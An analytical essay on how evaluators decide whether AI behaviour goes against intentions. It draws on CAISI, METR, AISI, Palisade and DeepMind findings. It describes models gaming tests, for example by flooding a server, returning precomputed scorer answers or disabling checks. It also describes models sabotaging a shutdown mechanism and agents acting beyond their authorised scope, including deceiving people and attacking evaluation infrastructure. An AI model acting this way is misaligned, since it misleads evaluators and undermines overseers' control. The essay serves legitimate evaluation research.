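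This suggests a way to fill gaps that does not depend entirely on intentions. Courts read some terms into a contract because the parties must have meant them, and others because law or custom requires them whatever the parties meant. If the law entitles the passenger to a refund and requires the airline to tell her so, an evaluator can fault the chatbot's silence without asking how the people who wrote the rule would have answered a carefully worded question. The chatbot has then broken a norm without necessarily going against its makers' intentions. But makers can also intend their model to follow such norms in general. A company that intends its model to obey the law has an intention about refunds even if nobody there has read the law on cancelled flights.

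The method is weaker where norms have not yet formed. People have had centuries to work out how a porter should treat a vase, but very little time to work out how a thousand software agents should behave when they discover they can leave messages for one another on a shared server.

### What a thing is for

Archaeologists often work out what an unlabelled machine was for with little help from texts. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an inventor is not the final authority on what her invention is for. He discusses the Antikythera mechanism, a set of ancient Greek gears that divers found in a shipwreck. Scholars concluded that it was a model of the heavens largely because its gear ratios would have made it a good one. They had no access to what its maker intended, and Dennett thinks that knowing this would not have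 settled the question.

Users can also change what a thing is for. In an earlier essay, Dennett imagines a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. It also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight, which is a mistake when the machine is in New York. If someone ships the unaltered machine to Panama and installs it to take the local coin, without consulting its designer, then accepting that coin is what the machine should do, and accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake.

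An evaluator who follows Dennett would therefore consider what a system does well and how people use it. An evaluator who considered only what it does well would misjudge goal-satisfaction failures, because the systems involved are often very skilful. Someone who didn't know the trained Lego arm's history would think it was an excellent machine for turning bricks upside down. Anyone who replies that nobody has a use for such a machine is appealing to what people want. Functions then depend on intentions again, though these may be the users' rather than the designers'. Relying on users' intentions is an advantage when designers no longer know how people use a system. But the evaluator still has to decide which users matter, as with the deployment functions proposed for AI systems.

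Judging by function also raises the question of what exactly has failed. A toaster can burn bread because its thermostat has worn out, although the design is sound, or because the designers chose a bad thermostat, in which case every toaster of that model burns bread. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero apply this distinction to programs in *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015). They define two ways in which an artefact can malfunction:

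- It *dysfunctions* if it sometimes or always fails to do what it is supposed to do.
- It *misfunctions* if it may do what it is supposed to do but also has unintended and undesirable effects.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue that software cannot "dysfunction", meaning that an individual copy cannot fail through a fault of its own. Programs do not wear out, and each copy does what the code determines, so when a program fails at its task the fault lies in the design. They allow that software can "misfunction", meaning that it does its task but also has unintended and undesirable effects, but only in a limited sense.

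On this view, saying that the Lego arm's software malfunctioned is misleading, because it ran as trained and the fault lay in the reward. The same applies to a language model, since every copy has the same weights, though "design fault" is a less natural term when nobody chose the weights one by one. The distinction helps a company decide what to repair, but an evaluator can't use it to decide whether anything needs repair, because that depends on what the program was supposed to do and which of its effects were "unintended".

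### Harm and fair treatment

The passenger who never heard about her refund may care very little about what the chatbot's makers meant or wrote down, and more about whether it harmed her. Harm is often easier to establish than intention, and it matters more. But judging by harm and judging by intention lead to different conclusions in several of the cases discussed so far.

| Behaviour | Against its makers' intentions? | Harmful? |
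|---|---|---|
| The Lego arm flips the brick in a laboratory | Yes | No |
| A system fabricates job applications, as its maker planned | No | Yes |
| The key-value store stores nothing | Yes | Yes, once anyone relies on it |
| The chatbot leaves out refunds | Undetermined | Yes, if the passenger loses money she was owed |

The top two rows show that harm cannot simply replace intention as the standard. Großmann makes the same point about the word "misaligned", since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Harmless exploits are worth detecting because the same flaw may do damage elsewhere. A laboratory that ignored the flipped brick because nobody was hurt would learn nothing about its reward before using it on a larger arm. Judging by harm also brings back the hindsight problem, unless the evaluator asks what harm people could have expected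 at the time.

A more sophisticated alternative is to judge AI behaviour by fair principles. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true ones. *A matter of principle?* (2025), by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, develops this idea and argues against treating human intentions as the target for alignment. They think intentions give too little guidance to a system that deals with many parties, and provide the wrong kind of justification. A company cannot justify the chatbot's silence to the passenger just by telling her that the airline wanted it. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that result from a fair process, which considers the claims of everyone the system affects.

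This is probably the best standard for the voucher case. A passenger in the middle of a cancelled journey has a strong claim to know that she can get a refund, and the airline's interest in selling vouchers is a weak reason to keep that from her. An evaluator can reach this conclusion regardless of what the rule's authors would have said. The airline's intentions still matter, because a business can reasonably expect a chatbot to do what it paid for, but they are one consideration among several.

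Großmann accepts that this is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. Experience so far suggests that the process may also produce principles as vague as anyone else's. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. According to He and colleagues, participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organisers filtered out many such conflicts, but some remained. Some of the resulting principles were also vague, such as choosing the response that is "most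 acceptable", which an evaluator could apply only by working out what the participants had meant.

Even a clear and fair set of principles would answer a different question from the intention standard. Gabriel and Keeling want to know how a system ought to treat people. The Lego researchers wanted to know why their arm was not stacking bricks, which has nothing to do with fairness. Both questions arise when a company adopts fair principles and intends its system to follow them. If the system then finds a way to score well on the company's measure of fairness while treating people badly, it has violated both the principles and the company's intentions. The company needs the principles to see that the treatment was unfair, and it needs to remember the measure's purpose to see that its own training went wrong.

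## How evaluators apply the standard to current AI systems

People who test AI models usually decide what a test is for before any model takes it. An evaluator who asks an agent to fix a bug wants to find out whether it can fix bugs. If the agent passes some other way, the evaluator can reject the result without knowing what the model's developer intended. Evaluators usually call such a pass cheating. They are applying a version of the intention standard based on the intentions of the test's designers rather than those of the model's designers.

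### What the test is meant to measure

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating in these tests as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation". In one task, an agent had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a known vulnerability in its software. CAISI reports that GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The agent passed because the automatic scorer checked only whether the server had gone down. But the evaluators wanted to know whether the agent could exploit the vulnerability, and flooding the server doesn't show that.

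The agent may have had no reason to think that flooding the server was wrong, but CAISI does not try to find out. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, says that what matters is "the violation of the evaluator's intent, not the question of the model's". As with the vegetarian's ham sandwich, a result can go against an intention without anyone being to blame. CAISI can ignore blame because it only wants to know whether to trust a score. NIST treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate problem.

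Hamin and Edelman give the following rates of successful cheating. These rates are lower bounds, because CAISI's search of its old test logs may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | The agent's task | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by breaking into a system | Looked up the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug from the past | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
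| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug from the past | Disabled a check or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Exploit a known vulnerability | Crashed the server by other means | 4.80% |

These figures come from 2025 and from models as recent as GPT-5. Combining the models also hides large differences between them. The 0.2% for SWE-bench Verified is five runs out of about 2,490. All five came from o4-mini, which cheated this way in 1% of its runs.

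CAISI found these cases by having language models read the logs. According to *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI gave the models a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, and a description of the intended solution. People then checked every successful case. Describing the intended solution is a sensible way to put an intention on record before the models judge anything, but it could also lead them to flag a good solution just because it differs from the expected one, the same mistake as treating Move 37 as a failure.

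One of the SWE-bench cases shows why CAISI doesn't rely on permissions alone. The agents had internet access so they could install the software they needed. o3 used a package manager to install a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair, and then read how someone else had fixed the bug. Installing packages was allowed. But an engineer who is the first to deal with a bug has no later version to copy the fix from, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would do in real work.

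The definition is harder to apply to failed attempts, which CAISI found to be much more common than successful ones. For example, agents often edited a copy of a server's source code to make it easier to attack, but this did not change the real server, which was elsewhere. CAISI had given them the copy to examine and test, so an edit might just have been an experiment. CAISI says the agents were "presumably" trying to change the real server. Since a failed attempt does not distort the score, evaluators have to work out what the agent was trying to do before they can call it cheating, and CAISI's definition was supposed to avoid that question.

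### Scope and stated rules

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies more on what it tells the model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or breaking the rules in order to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit".

A system's authorised scope is the set of actions and resources that someone has permitted for a task. Scope is especially useful in AISI's cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into simulated systems. A rule against hacking would make the test impossible, so AISI has to say what the agent may hack. An evaluator can often check from the log alone whether the agent stayed within scope. If the agent attacked the computer it was running on instead of the target, it left its scope, regardless of what it understood about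 the test.

The phrase "was not meant to" refers to intention again, and evaluators will sometimes need to consider intention. Suppose AISI set the task with the vulnerable server, and its rules named the server as the target but did not mention flooding. An agent that floods the server has attacked the right machine. Whether it stayed in scope depends on whether "scope" covers only which machines it may attack or also the kind of attack the task calls for. To decide, the evaluator would have to consider what the task was for, as CAISI does.

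Every model in AISI's analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did not consistently try more or less often. In the most striking case, AISI had misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. AISI's mistake did not give the model permission to attack AISI.

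### When a model recognises the intention

If a model can tell that its behaviour is not what the evaluator wanted, the evaluator presumably wanted something definite enough to recognise. The best-known evidence of this dates from June 2025, when METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, described its tests of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated. It also stopped the scorer from measuring the running time properly, so it seemed almost infinitely fast.

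After o3 planned to exploit the scoring in one of these tasks, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also added instructions to one task telling o3 to solve it in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the task in most of the 20 runs with each instruction. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to exploit it in 14 of 20 runs. With samples this small, METR could have missed a modest effect, but not one that removed the behaviour.

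The ten answers are good evidence that someone could infer this intention from the task, but weaker evidence than answers from ten different people would be, because they all came from one model. METR has better evidence from the people who attempted its tasks as a comparison with the models. Although they were paid more for higher scores, METR knows of only one who exploited a task as the models did. People had other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but they seem to have understood without being told that rewriting the scorer was not allowed.

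Intentions may still be indefinite in some cases. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user intended. METR suggests that models might treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, particularly in cybersecurity, where tasks already call for hacking. o3 may have misread clear intentions in these cases, or the tasks may have allowed more than one reading. We can't determine which from its answers, because a model sometimes answers confidently even when the evaluator had not decided what was intended.

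METR found some cases ambiguous. In one task, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers to some programming problems were stored nearby, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but it was unsure whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating. In another task, the instructions allowed only a few operations from a software library, and models often used others. Although the rule was clear, METR left this task out of its list because the models might have forgotten the rule, which would be a failure of skill rather than reward hacking.

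More recent models do not reliably recognise their own cheating either. When AISI asked models about actions that its monitor had flagged, the models described those actions as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. The reasoning that models write while they work often doesn't reveal the cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action. A model's admission can therefore help confirm a verdict of cheating, but its silence or denial is a poor reason to withdraw one.

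### Eight settings with an unintended way to succeed

Most of METR's examples involved code, but five of the eight settings built for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) need no programming. The paper counts behaviour as specification gaming if it scores highly and is "unintended by a model's developers or users". Most of the models tested date from 2025, including o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. All of them gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least often.

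The intention is much clearer in some settings than in others. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program accepts any answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read this program and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. It is hard to see how the user could have wanted this. In another setting, the model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that a particular wrong answer will get the most points. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count choosing that answer as gaming. But the intention is much less clear here, because someone who tells a person how a quiz will be marked might well expect them to use the information.

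In two settings, no single conversation can show that anything went wrong. In one, a customer-service model is instructed to give every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers compare how often it leaves out the link with friendly customers and with hostile ones, who would probably give it a bad rating. Leaving it out once might be a slip, but leaving it out mostly with hostile customers suggests that the ratings influence the model's behaviour. This comparison is a good way to detect such a pattern, but it gives some innocent models a score above zero, because the score is the difference between the two rates, with negative differences set to zero. If a model left out the link in 20% of both kinds of conversation, chance alone would give it an average score of about 2% over 100 conversations of each kind.

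Adding an instruction not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely did it anyway. The rate fell almost to zero in a setting where a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, but it fell much less in the coding settings. The sales result could mean that the models hadn't realised the sales were invalid for this purpose, or that they had but gave more weight to an explicit ban than to an implied one. The researchers note that developers outside a test seldom know which exploits to ban.

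Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues admit that their settings may contain ambiguities they did not notice. They are somewhat reassured that most settings had at least one model that seldom exploited them. This shows that a model could behave as they wanted, but not that the instructions ruled out other behaviour, because the model may have happened to follow the intended reading of a vague instruction.

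Their experiments on training are more informative here. They compared four pairs of models, where developers had made the second model in each pair by giving the first further reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The later model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Both models in a pair faced the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the difference. Training must have changed either how the models interpreted the tasks or how much they pursued the score at the expense of what they had understood. (Some earlier models also struggled to make enough progress to cheat, which accounts for part of the increase in the harder settings.)

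### How much a verdict can change

A decision about what counts as cheating can matter far more than one would expect from a rate of 1% or 2%. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

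METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A small example shows how the choice can have such an effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length, solves four of them properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is then

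$$\frac{4}{10} = 40\%, \qquad \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{7}{10} = 70\%,$$

depending on whether the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, leaves it out or counts it as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so on the other two the horizon lies beyond tasks of this length. If a model cheats mostly on the longest tasks, there may be little else to show where its success falls to half. METR says that leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

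An evaluator could be certain that every attempt was cheating and still not know which estimate to use, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure is fair for that attempt but may underestimate the model's ability. The three numbers are therefore not evidence that METR was unsure what its tasks were meant to measure, though METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

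If two reasonable evaluators disagreed about whether the three attempts in the example were cheating, they would also disagree about whether the model can do tasks of that length. METR also thinks the exact wording of a task's instructions can affect how often models cheat. Defining a solution more precisely in the instructions may therefore change both the model's behaviour and the evaluator's judgement of it.

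### Designs that leave less to judgement

Evaluators can reduce these disagreements by designing tests that nobody can pass honestly. ImpossibleBench, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic released in 2025, modifies common coding benchmarks so that they are impossible to solve as described. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues independently developed a similar design for their coding settings. They took ordinary programming problems and had a language model alter one of the tests so that it expected a subtly wrong output. A program can therefore pass every test only by getting at least one case wrong.

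Hill's notation for gaming a set of rules makes the advantage clear. If *M* is the set of programs that pass the tests and *G* is the set that do what the description asks, the design ensures that

$$M \cap G = \varnothing.$$

No program that passes ImpossibleBench's tests belongs to *G*, so evaluators can tell from the score how often a model cheated, without reading the code or asking what the model understood. NIST says that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often.

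The design still depends on the intention that the description should override the tests. Programmers sometimes treat a failing test as information about what a client wants, so a model that follows the test might think it is being helpful. The coding settings reduce this doubt by telling the model that it can stop without submitting anything if it notices a mistake, so a model that passes has ignored an easy way to report the problem. But impossible tasks are unusual, and a model may behave differently when honesty guarantees failure than when success is just difficult.

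Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant shortcuts in tasks that a model can solve without them. An agent playing the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, can also explore files, one of which contains the answer. The software records a hack if the agent opens that file. Each run consisted of three games in a row. Across 12 models and 21 games, the software recorded at least one hack in an average of 17.2% of runs, with model averages ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

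The researchers choose the forbidden actions before the model plays, so they can't invent an intention after seeing the result, which was Großmann's main worry about such judgements. But recording every time the file is opened doesn't distinguish an agent that was searching for the answer from one that was looking around. It is also debatable whether opening a file breaks any rules when the prompt contains only the rules of the game. Runs in which the prompt explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour provide stronger evidence. Hacking became less common for all five models then, but it did not disappear. Even with that prompt, the model has to work out which behaviour is unintended.

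Evaluators can use planted shortcuts and impossible tests only in environments built for the purpose. On ordinary benchmarks, they can instead demand more evidence before they call something cheating. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Language models read all 2,912 attempts, and people checked every finding that counted.

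Their rule is deliberately narrow. They count an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its commands show that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering work. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding, but they never require it, since models differ in how much reasoning they reveal. Under this rule, the edited copy of the server's code would not count, because the edit might have been an experiment. The rule also covers failed attempts, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's attempt to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the private numbers that had generated them. Its commands left little doubt about what it was doing.

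Cole and colleagues found exploit attempts in 38 of the 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. They recorded ambiguous specification gaming separately and did not count eleven borderline cases, such as measuring progress with an edited copy of a checking program. They also say that ten of the 38 were less clear-cut than the others. In these, agents had to write a program that turned drawings of unfamiliar parts into three-dimensional models, and they returned stored copies of public examples instead. Leaving out those ten gives 28 cases, while adding the eleven borderline ones to the original total gives 49. The rate is then somewhere between

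$$\frac{28}{2912} \approx 1.0\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{49}{2912} \approx 1.7\%.$$

Most evaluations would be easier to interpret if they reported a range like this, because readers could see how much the results depend on the doubtful cases. They depend very little on them in Cole and colleagues' evaluation, where setting eight scores to zero because of exploits lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were much more sensitive to such cases, so a vague standard can undermine some evaluations even though it did little harm in this one.

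Applying even a narrow rule requires some idea of the intended work. On a task to speed up the programming language MicroPython, Gemini 4 Argon added special shortcuts for functions in the practice programs. Cole and colleagues count these as exploit attempts. They also describe GPT-6.1 Sol speeding up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them, but present this as a failure to prepare for unfamiliar cases. Both models improved the score they could see in ways that did not carry over. Presumably the two cases are classified differently because shortcuts written for particular functions look deliberate, while a program can become too closely fitted to its examples by accident. The distinction is reasonable, but drawing it requires knowing what honest work on the task would look like.

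### Unclear instructions or ignored ones

A dispute about shutdown shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model ignored an instruction or received an unclear one. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Palisade reported that o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Other models did the same less often.

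Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were to blame, because the model could not both obey the shutdown message and complete the problems. They built a similar experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the instructions said | Gemini accepted the shutdown immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
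| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. When the DeepMind researchers moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, all three models always complied.

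The 7% is less alarming than it looks because DeepMind counted as a failure to comply anything except immediately asking for the next problem, including trying to submit answers early or save them. Nobody had told the model to accept the shutdown, so it is hard to say that saving its work went against anyone's intention. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance.

The second version of the instructions is the important one because it mentioned this very situation and told the model to comply, though it did not say whether complying or finishing the problems took priority. In the 16% of runs where Gemini did not comply immediately, it sometimes just listed the files on the computer, but sometimes it tried to remove the shutdown program's permission to run. Listing the files might be acceptable on some readings of the instructions, but no sensible reading allows the model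 to disable the shutdown program.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. In 89% of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the second version, this reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A puzzle about getting round a shutdown would be strange, but people do set AI models strange puzzles. Even if the experimenters had a definite intention, the artificial situation could have left some room for doubt about it.

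In Palisade's own follow-up experiments, clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's, possibly because DeepMind had also told the model to keep asking for the next problem. DeepMind added that instruction after noticing that Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to comply with the shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply, as well as which instruction mattered more.

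DeepMind concluded that the experiment gives little evidence that models have a drive to survive, and points more to accidents caused by unclear instructions. This convincingly explains why the models behaved as they did, but it does not make the behaviour intended. If the experimenters wanted the shutdown to take priority all along, disabling the shutdown program went against their intention under the old wording too. The new wording clarified that intention without changing it, much as moving the coin in a few CoinRun training levels clarified the goal for the agent.

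Another possible, more worrying explanation is that a model might infer that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and avoid the shutdown unless an explicit instruction outweighs that reason. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning included statements that it needed a way to finish its main task or keep its progress. A model that avoids shutdown for this reason would pass the test with the clearest instructions, but it could still resist in a new situation that nobody had thought to write an instruction for. Evaluators would then again have to decide what its designers had intended.

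### Actions outside a test's authorised scope

The consequences are more serious when an agent can reach systems outside the test. AISI reviewed 122 runs of its agents and found that most went as intended, but in 10 an agent acted beyond the scope of the testing parameters. These 10 runs contained 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says they were not 19 separate incidents, because most belonged to one long series of actions by a single agent. The number of incidents depends on how one groups the actions, but AISI could judge each action out of scope without settling that number.

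Some of these actions involved trying to deceive real people, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately made the tests very hard, and configuration mistakes sometimes led agents to believe wrongly that they could not succeed within the scope of the task. An agent in that position faces a conflict between finishing its task and staying in scope, similar to the one in the shutdown experiments.

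An agent that believes a task is impossible within its authorised scope still has no permission to go beyond that scope, just as a locksmith who can't open a customer's door has no permission to try the neighbour's. AISI also found that the misconfigured tests did not fully explain the agent's behaviour, because in some runs it behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.
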